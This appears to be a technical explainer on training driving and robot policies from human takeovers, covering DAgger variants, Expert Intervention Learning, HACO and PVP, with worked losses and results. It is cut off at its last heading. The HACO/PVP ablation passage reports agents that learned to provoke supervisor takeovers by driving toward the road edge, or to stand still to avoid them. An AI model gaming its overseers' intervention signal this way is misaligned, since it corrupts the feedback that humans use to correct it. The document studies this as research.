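# Human takeovers as implicit preference signals in autonomous driving and robotic manipulation

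## What a takeover tells a learning agent

Self-driving vehicles and robot arms can learn from human takeovers, in which a person watches the machine, takes control when it is about to go wrong, and hands control back afterwards. Takeovers keep training safe and supply extra demonstrations. Researchers also treat them as implicit preferences, which are inferred from what a person does or doesn't do rather than by asking. A takeover suggests that some other action was better than the one the machine was about to take. Methods differ in what they infer from this. The inference can fail when people take over late, clumsily, or for reasons that have little to do with the machine's last action.

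Suppose an agent learning to drive on a two-lane road keeps the wheel straight as it approaches a parked car in its lane. The supervisor waits a second or two, then steers left around the car, returns to the lane and lets go of the wheel. The resulting log covers a few seconds and records who was in control at each step.

The *state*, s, describes the situation in which the agent acts, such as the car's position and speed and the distance to the obstacle. An *action* is the command at one time step, such as a steering angle. The *policy*, π, is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability π(a | s) in a given state. In that log, the policy proposed a_n, wheel straight, and the human did a_h, wheel to the left. A state with two actions, one marked as better, makes a *preference pair*. Many methods also train a *critic*, or Q-function, which estimates how good an action is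 in a state, including its later consequences. A *replay buffer* stores recorded steps so that training can reuse them. *Gating* is the rule or habit that determines when control passes from the agent to the supervisor, which in this scene is the person's judgement.

### From copying to taking over

The simplest use of human driving data is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to give high probability to the action a person took in each recorded state, usually by minimising −log π(a_h | s). A good driver almost never heads for a parked car at close range, so the recording contains no example of how to get out of that position. One small error takes the agent into states that the recording lacks, where it makes further errors. This mismatch between the states in the training data and those the agent reaches by its own actions is called *distribution shift*.

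Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps once it drives by itself. At an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, that bound allows an error at every step, whereas errors that did not compound would average one per run. In their kart-racing experiment, where the kart could fall off the track, more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and taught the learner nothing about recovery.

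Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the learner trains on that recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state the learner visits. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the loop repeats. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. The theoretical bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert also improves. It now grows with uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the total result if the expert acts from then on. Where an expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

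Labelling every state is awkward for a person, though. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer by watching the car respond. Under DAgger, the human's command may never reach the car, or may reach it only on some steps, since one version of the algorithm makes a weighted random choice at each step about whose action to execute. The driver experiences this as lag in the controls and begins to over-correct, which makes the labels worse.

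In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until a human expert judges that it has left the set of safe states. The expert then takes sole control and returns it once the car is safe again. Only the stretches under human control enter the training set.

The test resembled the scene above. The car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned on 10,000 expert labels, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The test used only five obstacle layouts. Kelly and colleagues claim little statistical weight for the result and treat it as a reason for more testing on real vehicles.

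They also used the timing of takeovers, although not to train the policy. The learner was an ensemble of neural networks trained for the same task, and the researchers logged how much the networks disagreed each time the expert stepped in. They averaged the last quarter of those values to set a threshold. In simulation, a car that started in states with disagreement above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as one that started below it. The timing of a takeover therefore carries information about how dangerous the state is when the driver is an expert and the task is this simple.

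### Four readings of one event

HG-DAgger trains the agent to copy the human's actions but doesn't use the action the agent was about to take, the seconds before the takeover, or the long stretches without one. Later methods draw training signals from these parts of the log, and they interpret the takeover in four ways.

On the narrowest reading, a takeover means that the human's action was better than the agent's in that state. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, start from this idea and turn each takeover into preference pairs. In the parked-car scene, the pair would be "left" over "straight". The agent may learn little from such a comparison, even when it is true. If the supervisor waited too long and had to wrench the wheel over, that was better than crashing, but a good driver would have avoided that state.

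The trouble starts some steps before the person grabs the wheel, so one can mark the *pre-takeover segment*, the last steps of agent control, as bad. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) does this. Someone must then decide how many steps to include. Too short a window misses the cause, while too long a window also marks ordinary driving as bad.

The same work also uses *non-intervention*, the stretches in which the person watches and leaves the agent in control, as a sign that the agent's actions were good enough. Those actions may not have been the best available or what the supervisor would have done, but they gave no cause to step in. Such stretches can make up most of a log, and they contain the calm driving that corrections lack; Spencer and colleagues found that a model car trained on corrections alone drove jerkily. This reading depends on the supervisor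 paying attention. It also conflicts with the previous reading, because the agent's last second of straight driving before a takeover is both a stretch without intervention and part of the lead-up to the takeover. Any method that uses both readings has to decide where the lead-up begins.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats a takeover as a penalty. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that minimises the penalty. The critic carries the penalty back to earlier steps without a fixed window. If each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before it, a state from which a single takeover will certainly follow ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. The method doesn't require the human's own action to be good. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before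 a collision. It is more useful to teach the car to avoid whatever led up to the braking than to teach it to slam on the brakes. More generally, Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well.

This reading requires people to step in more often when the agent acts badly. The penalty also contains no information about where the car should go. An agent that stopped in the road would collect no penalty unless the supervisor took over for that too.

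### Behaviour as evidence of preference

The more familiar way to learn what people prefer is to ask them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. People could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

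Unlike a choice between two clips of behaviour, a takeover needs no separate session, because someone has to supervise the agent anyway. The agent's action and the supervisor's also belong to the same state, whereas the two clips generally start from different ones. However, both clips show things that happened, while nobody sees what the agent's rejected action would have led to. The supervisor also has no way to mark the two actions as equally good. Finally, people can judge clips of behaviour they could not perform themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but a takeover can serve as a demonstration only if the supervisor can drive the car or move the arm.

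*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) covers both kinds of evidence by modelling human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, as with two clips, or implicit. Applying the model requires specifying the options and the robot behaviour each one corresponds to. The person picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the corresponding behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and as β grows without limit it becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other.

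"Reward-rational (implicit) choice" covers several kinds of human feedback, of which switching a robot off is the closest to a takeover. The person could have done nothing and let the robot finish what it was about to do, but instead made it stay where it was for the rest of the time. The robot can treat this as a comparison between two trajectories and infer that the one it had planned was worse.

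Under this scheme, a turn of the steering wheel can be treated as a choice from different sets of options. If the choice is whether to step in, the options are to take over or to leave the agent alone. The cost reading and the reading of non-intervention both use this set. If the choice is which command to give, the options can be all the steering angles the person could have used, as with a demonstration, or only the person's angle and the agent's, which gives a preference pair. The same movement leads to different conclusions depending on the set. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it, so the designer may get it wrong and infer the wrong reward. For example, a designer would be wrong to treat non-intervention as a choice if the supervisor was looking at a phone when the agent drifted.

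### The pairwise loss, worked through

With only two options the choice rule becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from pairwise comparisons. The probability that someone prefers option 1 to option 2 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Only the difference in scores matters. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare it with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how likely one player is to beat the other. They fitted a reward function to people's answers in this way and then trained an agent on that reward.

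One can also skip the reward function, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does for control tasks. The method first replaces reward with *advantage*, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, counting later consequences. It does this because people seem to judge whether behaviour is heading the right way. Two clips that end before the goal have the same reward so far, but a person would prefer one that moves towards the goal to one that moves away from it.

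The next step uses a standard result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their actions varied. For the best such policy, the advantage of an action equals β · log π(a | s), where β is now the weight on that bonus. Putting this in place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry model, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice, gives a loss on the policy itself. For a single takeover it is

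loss = −log sigmoid(β [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)]).

Cai and colleagues use a loss that is small when the policy gives the human's action a much higher probability than the agent's action. Training with this loss requires neither a reward function nor a critic.

As an example, suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and β = 1. The agent's action was 0, straight ahead, and the human's was 0.3. The loss then depends only on the policy's mean. The table compares this loss with the cloning loss for the same human action, where the cloning loss is measured from its own minimum.

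| Mean steering of the policy | Modelled probability of the human's choice | Pairwise loss | Cloning loss above its minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent's action) | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 0.15 (halfway) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 (the human's action) | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 (twice the human's action) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

Moving the policy's mean from 0 to the human's action, 0.3, lowers the pairwise loss, as it should. But the loss keeps falling beyond that point, so a policy that swerves twice as hard as the human scores better than one that matches the human. At a mean of 0.6, both recorded actions are unlikely, but "straight" is much less likely than "left", and the loss depends only on the ratio of their likelihoods. If training can also shrink the standard deviation, a policy that swerves too little can still have a low loss. With a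 mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the loss is only 0.002, although the swerve is a third too small. A single pair therefore determines little more than which side of the halfway point between the two actions the policy should favour.

Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that, with a finite set of comparisons, many policies can reach the same lowest loss, including some that put high probability on actions absent from the data. Their correction multiplies the log-probability of the rejected option by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay near recorded actions. In the steering example, with the standard deviation fixed, the corrected loss is lowest at a mean of 0.3/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.5, that mean is still 0.6, so the correction keeps the mean from growing without limit but does not bring it back to what the human did.

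Behaviour cloning anchors the policy more directly. Adding the two losses with equal weight, as in the last column, puts the best mean at about 0.35. Cai and colleagues also add a cloning term, with β set to 0.1, which would put the best mean in this example at about 0.31. In their driving tests, with a program as supervisor, the policy trained on the pairwise loss alone succeeded on 4 per cent of drives, compared with 42 per cent for cloning alone and 81 per cent for the two together. Training without cloning also required the supervisor to drive about three times as much as training with both losses. Their pairs cover predicted future states as well as the state of the takeover, so the figures do not isolate the simple loss above, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. The rejected action adds useful information once something else keeps the policy near sensible behaviour.

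### The simulators

Much of this research takes place in simulation, where a bad policy harms nobody, and a few environments recur.

- **MetaDrive.** *MetaDrive* (2021) introduced this driving simulator, which builds an unlimited range of road scenes by procedural generation and by replaying recorded real traffic.
- **CARLA with Bench2Drive.** CARLA is a driving simulator and Bench2Drive a set of test drives on it, with 220 routes in 44 types of traffic situation, as *BLUE* (2026) describes it. The routes are about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), and the main results are a driving score and a success rate. Both works use it to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pretrained models that map images and instructions to vehicle or robot actions.
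- **Robosuite and Robomimic.** *robosuite* (2020) describes a framework for simulating robot arms on the MuJoCo physics engine, with nine standard tasks in its first full release. Robomimic, which came out with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), supplies human demonstrations and learning algorithms. Its tasks include lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut on a peg, and *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) notes that one group of its datasets comes from six operators of differing skill.

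A simulator also lets researchers replace the person with a *simulated supervisor*, a program that decides when to take over and what to do. Cai and colleagues use one in MetaDrive that takes control for ten steps whenever the agent's predicted path includes a crash or leaves the road, or the car is too slow. Such a program makes experiments easy to repeat and compare. But it has no lapses of attention and applies the same rule every time, so it tests the four readings much less strictly than a human driver would.

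## Expert Intervention Learning: a model car that also learns when nobody takes over

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which trains on the whole log of a supervised drive, including the stretches that HG-DAgger discards. Their 2021 journal article added an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor.

One reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' conference paper wrote that learning from non-intervention was not new. Researchers in interactive machine learning had already studied what a teacher's inaction means, and one earlier social robot had announced its next action so that its teacher could step in. EIL's contribution was to state the idea formally, with an objective, a loss for each part of the log, and a theorem about the result.

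### The good-enough region

A supervisor rarely needs the car to drive exactly as they would. Most would accept any of several lines through a corner, for example. EIL represents this tolerance as a region G of state-action pairs that the supervisor considers *good enough*. In the parked-car scene, G might contain "straight" at 50 metres from the obstacle and "left" at 15 metres, but not "straight" at 15 metres.

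The method assumes that the supervisor leaves the agent in control while it stays inside G, even where they would have chosen another action. It also assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the agent leaves G and drives back into it. The agent's objective is to minimise

P[(s, π(s)) is outside G] + λ · P[π(s) ≠ a_h].

The first probability covers the states the agent reaches while in control. The second covers the states the human passes through after a takeover, and λ sets its weight. Both depend on the current policy, since a different policy would reach different states and lead to different takeovers.

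Spencer and colleagues reason that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert about every state. Learning the boundary of G takes much less information from the expert, because the learner only needs to know which side of the boundary each step fell on, and the expert indicates this by intervening or not.

The weak point is the assumption that the expert takes over promptly. The same reviewer expected this assumption to fail with real people, who are inconsistent and whose idea of "good enough" shifts.

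### From a log to three constraints

EIL learns a cost function Q(s, a), and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B on this cost separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Despite its name, Q is not a critic in the usual sense, because nothing links the cost of one step to the costs of later steps. Each part of a run constrains Q.

| Part of the run | Constraint | Hinge loss |
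|---|---|---|
| Agent in control, no takeover soon afterwards | Q(s, a_n) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a_n) − B) |
| Last steps of agent control before a takeover | Q(s, a_n) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a_n)) |
| Human in control | Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)) |

The last column uses *hinge losses* because a count of broken constraints, though it would match the objective most directly, is hard to minimise. Each loss is zero while its constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

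Suppose B is 0, as in the experiments, and the current cost of driving straight is −0.3. On an empty road, this cost satisfies the constraint, so the loss is 0. Just before a takeover, the same cost gives a loss of 0.3, and training raises the cost. Suppose instead that the human steers left in a state where the costs are 0.2 for left, −0.5 for straight and 0.6 for right. The cost of left is 0.7 higher than the cost of straight, so the loss is 0.7. The comparison with right adds nothing to the loss, because left already has a lower cost.

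A designer can also mark the first part of the human's driving as bad. This does not conflict with copying the human, because in a bad state every action can have a cost above B while the human's action still has the lowest.

After each run, EIL adds the new labels to the old ones and refits the cost function, as DAgger does with its policy. The total loss is the sum of the two threshold losses plus λ times the imitation loss, with λ set to 1 in the experiments.

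As printed, the losses have no margin, so a cost function that equals B for every action in every state has zero loss on all three rows, although it ranks no action above any other. The fitted result can therefore depend on where training starts, unless the implementation adds a margin.

### The theorem and a counterexample

Refitting the cost function changes how the agent drives, which changes the states it reaches and the data for the next fit. Spencer and colleagues handle this by treating training as a repeated game, as Ross and colleagues did for DAgger. In each round, the current policy drives, and the states it reaches define that round's loss. The learner then chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far.

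Two quantities describe how well this goes after N rounds. One is ε_N, the average loss of the best single set of parameters, chosen with hindsight. The other is the *regret* γ_N, the amount by which the learner's actual average loss exceeded ε_N. The theorem states that at least one of the N policies has an expected loss, on the states it reaches itself, of no more than

ε_N + γ_N.

The proof bounds the learner's average loss over the rounds by ε_N + γ_N. The best policy's loss can't exceed that average, so the same bound applies to it. For suitably curved losses, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

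The argument applies to each part of the loss separately. With only the threshold losses, the guarantee holds even if the supervisor does nothing but press an emergency stop. With only the imitation loss, which is how HG-DAgger trains, the guarantee covers how well the agent copies recoveries but not how often it needs them.

The paper's appendix illustrates the difference with an agent that starts at a point where it can go left or right. Going left leads to a bad state, where the supervisor takes over and goes left again, while going right leads to no takeover. HG-DAgger's data therefore contain only one action to imitate, which is going left in the bad state. An agent that goes left both times matches that action and has an imitation loss of 0, yet it causes a takeover on every run. An agent that goes right at the start also has an imitation loss of 0, because it never reaches the bad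 state. The threshold losses distinguish the two agents, with a penalty of 2 for the one that goes left and 0 for the one that goes right.

This is a worst case for HG-DAgger. Kelly and colleagues started from a cloned policy, and ordinary demonstrations would normally include the right turn at the start. EIL's own guarantee limits the hinge loss, which a flat cost function can bring to zero, so it does not directly limit the number of takeovers.

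### The test on the car

The car was a one-tenth-scale MuSHR, an open-source research racer with a short-range laser scanner, a camera and a small onboard computer. It had to follow a rough reference path around a rectangular indoor track. The path could turn too sharply or run through obstacles, so the car could not follow it exactly. Spencer and colleagues trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn.

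At each step the controller chose from 64 *motion primitives*, which are short prepared manoeuvres of 15 commands covering about 3 metres. It carried out the first command of the cheapest primitive and then chose again. The cost was a weighted sum of four features of the predicted path, plus a constant:

- whether it crossed a boundary
- how sharply it curved
- how far it stayed from the nearest obstacle
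- how far it strayed from the reference path

Learning to drive therefore meant finding five numbers, which helps explain why about a minute of human control, or a few hundred steps, was enough. When the human drove, a program matched the car's path to the most similar primitive and recorded that primitive as the human's action.

The researchers told the human expert to step in as consistently as possible, based on collision risk and jerky steering. Every method began with the same very poor weights and one complete example drive. The table gives the results for the right turn. The first two columns of figures show how many steps each method needed before its policy consistently avoided collisions, and the last two describe the policies after 24 runs of 70 steps.

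| Driver | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger needed fewer steps of both kinds than EIL to learn to avoid collisions. At 70 steps per run, its total corresponds to 8 runs, compared with 16 for EIL. But EIL drove more smoothly, with jerkiness 38 per cent lower than HG-DAgger's and close to the human's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the calm stretches in EIL's training data, which HG-DAgger's data lacked.

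A reviewer suggested that EIL needed more data because it was learning both to avoid the wall and to steer smoothly. That fits the expert's instructions, which were to take over for jerky driving as well as for danger. Behaviour cloning steered the most smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions, so smoothness alone is not enough. EIL also drove slightly closer to obstacles than HG-DAgger, and both kept much less distance than the human.

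The evidence from the real car is thin because it comes from one corner and the table gives a single figure per method, with no measure of spread. In the conference paper, Spencer and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that learning from recoveries alone can harm performance. The later journal article cites the same figures as evidence of a "clear performance boost" from implicit feedback, which holds for the steering but not for the number of samples.

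In simulation, EIL did need less data. In both the hallway and the turn, it came closest to the expert's choices for a given number of either expert steps or total steps. HG-DAgger is EIL without the threshold losses, so the comparison isolates the value of the added labels. But the simulated supervisor suited the method unusually well. It scored actions with a hand-tuned cost function built from the same features as the learner's, and it took over whenever the score passed a fixed threshold. The learner could therefore copy the expert exactly, and every takeover fit the assumptions behind G. The simulation also measured the gap between the learner's and the expert's choices rather than the time until the car stopped colliding.

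EIL's success may also depend on having a few well-chosen features. In Cai and colleagues' comparison in MetaDrive, where the agent had 259 sensor readings and a real person supervised, EIL succeeded on 1 per cent of test drives.

### How far back the blame should go

EIL marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, in runs of only 50 to 70 steps. The number comes from the planner, which looks 15 steps ahead. A bad position has typically been within the planner's range for about 15 steps before the car reaches it, so the poor choices fall within that window. Spencer and colleagues judged this window to be much longer than the expert's reaction time, so they based its length on the planner.

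The window also determines which steps count as good, because EIL labels every earlier step of agent control that way. If a car begins to drift 25 steps before the supervisor reacts, a 15-step window labels the first ten steps of the drift as good driving, which is worse than leaving them out. A 40-step window would mark the whole drift as bad, but also the 15 steps of normal driving before it.

Spencer and colleagues write that a badly chosen window lowers performance gradually, and only to HG-DAgger's level, but a later experiment suggests that mislabelling can do more damage. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied human supervisors in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. Some takeovers came late because the person was slow or waited to see whether the agent would recover. The researchers also asked supervisors to take over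 later as the agent improved, to imitate growing trust.

Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps for EIL. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the shorter window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps before a takeover contain both good and bad driving, so they finally marked as good only the steps outside the 30-step window. Even so, every EIL run on a four-lane highway ended early, through a crash or by leaving the road, after an average distance of 129.7 units. HG-DAgger averaged 509.5 units and ended early on 85 per cent of runs. EIL also drove the fastest, which fits their explanation that the good labels made its cost function too optimistic. EIL compared better at a roundabout, where it completed about as many drives as HG-DAgger and had fewer early endings.

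The alternative method compares whole segments of driving instead of blaming each step in a fixed window. The supervisor grades how late each takeover was, from 1 to 4, and training compares the segments using the Bradley-Terry model. A segment that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the segment with the takeover. Many such comparisons help to identify which steps were responsible. On the highway, this method averaged 927.7 units, and 34 per cent of runs ended early. With inaccurate grades, the figures worsened to 705.7 units and 58 per cent, so the improvement partly depends on people judging their own lateness well.

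EIL can also mark the first moments of human control as bad, but Spencer and colleagues left this option off because their expert was skilled. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on human interventions, provides some evidence that these moments need separate treatment. On a whiteboard-erasing task, the robot succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the penalty came after the operator had adjusted to the robot's position. Success fell to 50 per cent when the penalty came at the start of the takeover, because training then treated the operator's adjusting movements as part of the recovery.

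### Supervisors who are too strict, too patient or inconsistent

The boundary of G depends on how strict the supervisor is as well as on the road. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the cost at which the programmed expert stepped in, using five settings from very strict to very lenient, and compared the learners after 200 steps. An intermediate setting worked best. A strict supervisor uses more expert time and prevents the mistakes that would teach the learner most. In the extreme case, the expert drives all the time and the method amounts to behaviour cloning. A very lenient supervisor almost never steps in, so the learner gets almost no corrections or demonstrations.

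Patience also affects how much a robot can learn from a stretch without a takeover. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) warn in *Old Experience, New Lessons* that copying a robot's uninterrupted actions can reinforce mediocre behaviour. EIL is less prone to this because it only keeps the cost of those actions below a threshold, so the robot can still choose lower-cost ones. Li and colleagues keep the recorded situations but replace the robot's old actions with suggestions from later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections. On a real tomato-picking task, their robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a method that learned from the corrections alone.

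An inconsistent expert is harder to deal with. In 2021, Spencer and colleagues added an experiment in CarRacing, a simple driving video game seen from above, with three steering actions and a fixed low acceleration. The expert was a trained neural network whose scores also determined when it took over. It often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states were labeled bad. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving.

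HG-DAgger reached that ceiling even though it doesn't use good and bad labels, so erratic takeovers must also do harm in another way, probably by determining the states in which the expert gives demonstrations. DAgger avoids that problem because it has no takeovers.

People can also be inconsistent after taking over. A reviewer raised the case of an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The strict constraints then contradict each other, since each side would need a lower cost than the other. With the hinge loss, equal costs for left and right satisfy both demonstrations. The car would still go around the obstacle, because it picks one of its 64 primitives rather than an average.

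Spencer and colleagues regard the CarRacing result as a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect training. This evidence is indirect, because a neural network's scoring errors need not resemble a person's lapses. The conference paper had promised a user study with less consistent experts, but the journal article used the network instead. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, also write that one can't expect average drivers to intervene consistently. They borrowed EIL's way of dividing up a drive but not its training method. They allow for slow reactions by extending each recorded pedal correction backwards along the road, by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds.

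EIL has no model of why a supervisor holds back. *MILE* (2025) tries to provide one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled rather than after a single bad action.

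## HACO and PVP: scoring human actions above the agent's in a driving simulator

A critic doesn't need Expert Intervention Learning's fixed window before each takeover, but it normally learns from a task reward that someone has to design, such as points for progress and penalties for crashes. HACO and PVP train a critic from takeovers alone. Both give the human's action a higher value than the agent's action in the same state, then spread these values to the steps around the takeover.

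### How HACO scores a takeover

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO, which has two critics. The first learns a *proxy value*, which stands in for the value that a reward would have produced. Training minimises

I · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + [Q(s, a) − y]²,

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and a is the action the car carried out. The first term lowers the value of the agent's proposal and raises the value of the human's action. The second is a *temporal-difference* (TD) loss, which pulls the value of each step towards a target y computed from the next step. Without a reward, that target is the next step's value multiplied by a discount of 0.99, plus a bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied. In this way, values also reach the stretches in which nobody stepped in.

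The second critic, Q_int, predicts the cost of the takeovers that an action will lead to. Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and a takeover costs

C = 1 − cos(a_n, a_h).

The cosine measures how closely the two pairs align, so the cost runs from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the parked-car scene, suppose the agent's action is (0, 0.5), straight ahead with some throttle. The cost is 0.14 if the human steers left and keeps the throttle, (0.3, 0.5), and 1.86 if the human steers left and brakes, (0.3, −0.5). The cosine ignores size, so the cost is 0 between a slight turn with light throttle and a turn ten times as sharp with ten times the throttle.

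This cost applies only to the first step of a takeover, because Li and colleagues assume the human objected to the agent's action at that step. The policy maximises the proxy value plus the variety bonus, minus Q_int.

Li and colleagues scale the cost because people react late. By the time the human steps in, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a constant cost would penalize the correction as heavily as the mistake. With the cosine, the cost is small when the agent is already steering in the same direction as the human.

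### One takeover through PVP

A year later, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplified the design. PVP has one critic and no takeover cost. For every step under human control, the critic should give the human's action a value of +1 and the agent's proposal a value of −1:

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]².

A TD loss covers all recorded steps, whoever was driving:

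[Q(s, a) − 0.99 · max Q(s′, a′)]²,

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there.

Expanding the first loss gives twice HACO's difference, Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h), plus the squares of both Q-values and a constant. The squares keep the Q-values from growing without limit. When Peng and colleagues trained PVP on the difference alone in the CARLA simulator, the success rate fell from 73 to 27 per cent.

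Suppose the human steers left around the parked car while the agent would have gone straight, and the critic assigns 0.4 to "straight" and 0.2 to "left". The loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 2.60. Training moves the value of "straight" towards −1 and the value of "left" towards +1, and the policy, which is trained to choose the highest-valued action, begins to turn left.

One step earlier, the agent was driving straight with nobody intervening. If the critic fits its labels exactly, the target for that step is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Ten steps before the takeover, which is one second in MetaDrive, the target is 0.90. The critic gives a high value to driving towards the parked car because its targets are computed as if the agent will turn left on arrival.

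Early in training, that assumption is false. For steering, PVP builds on TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that approximates the best next action with the policy's own choice. The target for the earlier step is −0.99 while the policy would still drive straight on, and rises to 0.99 once the policy has learned to turn. PVP therefore assigns low value to the steps before a takeover only until the agent has learned the correction, whereas Expert Intervention Learning labels them as bad permanently. PVP's approach is appropriate when the human takes over in time, but after a late takeover the agent may learn only the last-moment swerve.

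The −1 labels have a weakness too. PVP applies them throughout the takeover, even when the agent now agrees with the human. If both would turn left by the same amount, the critic is trained to value the same action at both +1 and −1, and the best compromise is 0. In the driving tests, people reacted to how the car moved. They didn't see the agent's proposed actions during a takeover or reject them one by one. The screen showed the agent's next action only in MiniGrid, a slow grid-world puzzle.

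### Agents that park and agents that provoke takeovers

HACO's takeover cost and the exact form of that cost both turned out to be essential. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended HACO with a further cost for disturbing the traffic behind the car, and reported the same set of ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time. The table shows success on test drives without a human.

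| Version | HACO | HAIM-DRL | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | 85% | Usually reached its destination |
| Constant takeover cost | 0% | 2% | Stayed at its starting point |
| No takeover cost | 0% | 2% | Drove towards the edge of the road |
| Rare, long takeovers | 39.7% | 39.7% | Reached its destination less often |

With a constant cost of 1, the agents learned to stay almost still. They scored 23 and 25 points on the test reward, which comes mainly from moving forward, compared with about 350 for the full methods. Li and colleagues attribute this to the timing of takeovers, which often assigned the cost to the wrong action, so the agents could not work out how to drive. Standing still is also an easy way to avoid takeovers.

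Without a penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to make the human take over. The proxy value reflects how well the human and the agent drive together. When the agent heads for the edge of the road, the human steps in with an action to which the critic assigns a high value, and the TD loss passes some of that value back to the actions that led there. The agent therefore learns to drive toward the edge, and in testing, where no human takes over, the car leaves the road.

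Peng and colleagues met the same problem when they replaced the fixed values with a reward of +1 for each human action. They could not balance it with a reward of −1 for the agent's rejected action, because a TD target needs the next state, and the state that action would have led to is unknown. With a discount of 0.99, one second of human control is worth about 9.6 and endless human control is worth 100, while driving well alone earns no reward. The policy failed to learn however much the human helped. PVP's fixed values don't accumulate, so a long takeover is worth no more than a short one. That is probably why PVP doesn't need a separate takeover cost.

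The last row of the table compares two styles of supervision tried by the same driver. Frequent short takeovers worked much better than rare long ones. This may be partly because HACO penalizes the agent once per takeover, so a long takeover supplies many human actions but only one penalty. Another method might benefit more from long demonstrations.

These ablations are weaker evidence than they appear in the two columns. Most were single runs. The two groups' figures are remarkably close for experiments with a human driver, and both include the same 39.7 per cent, so together they provide little more evidence than one experiment.

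### What the drivers did and what the agents learned

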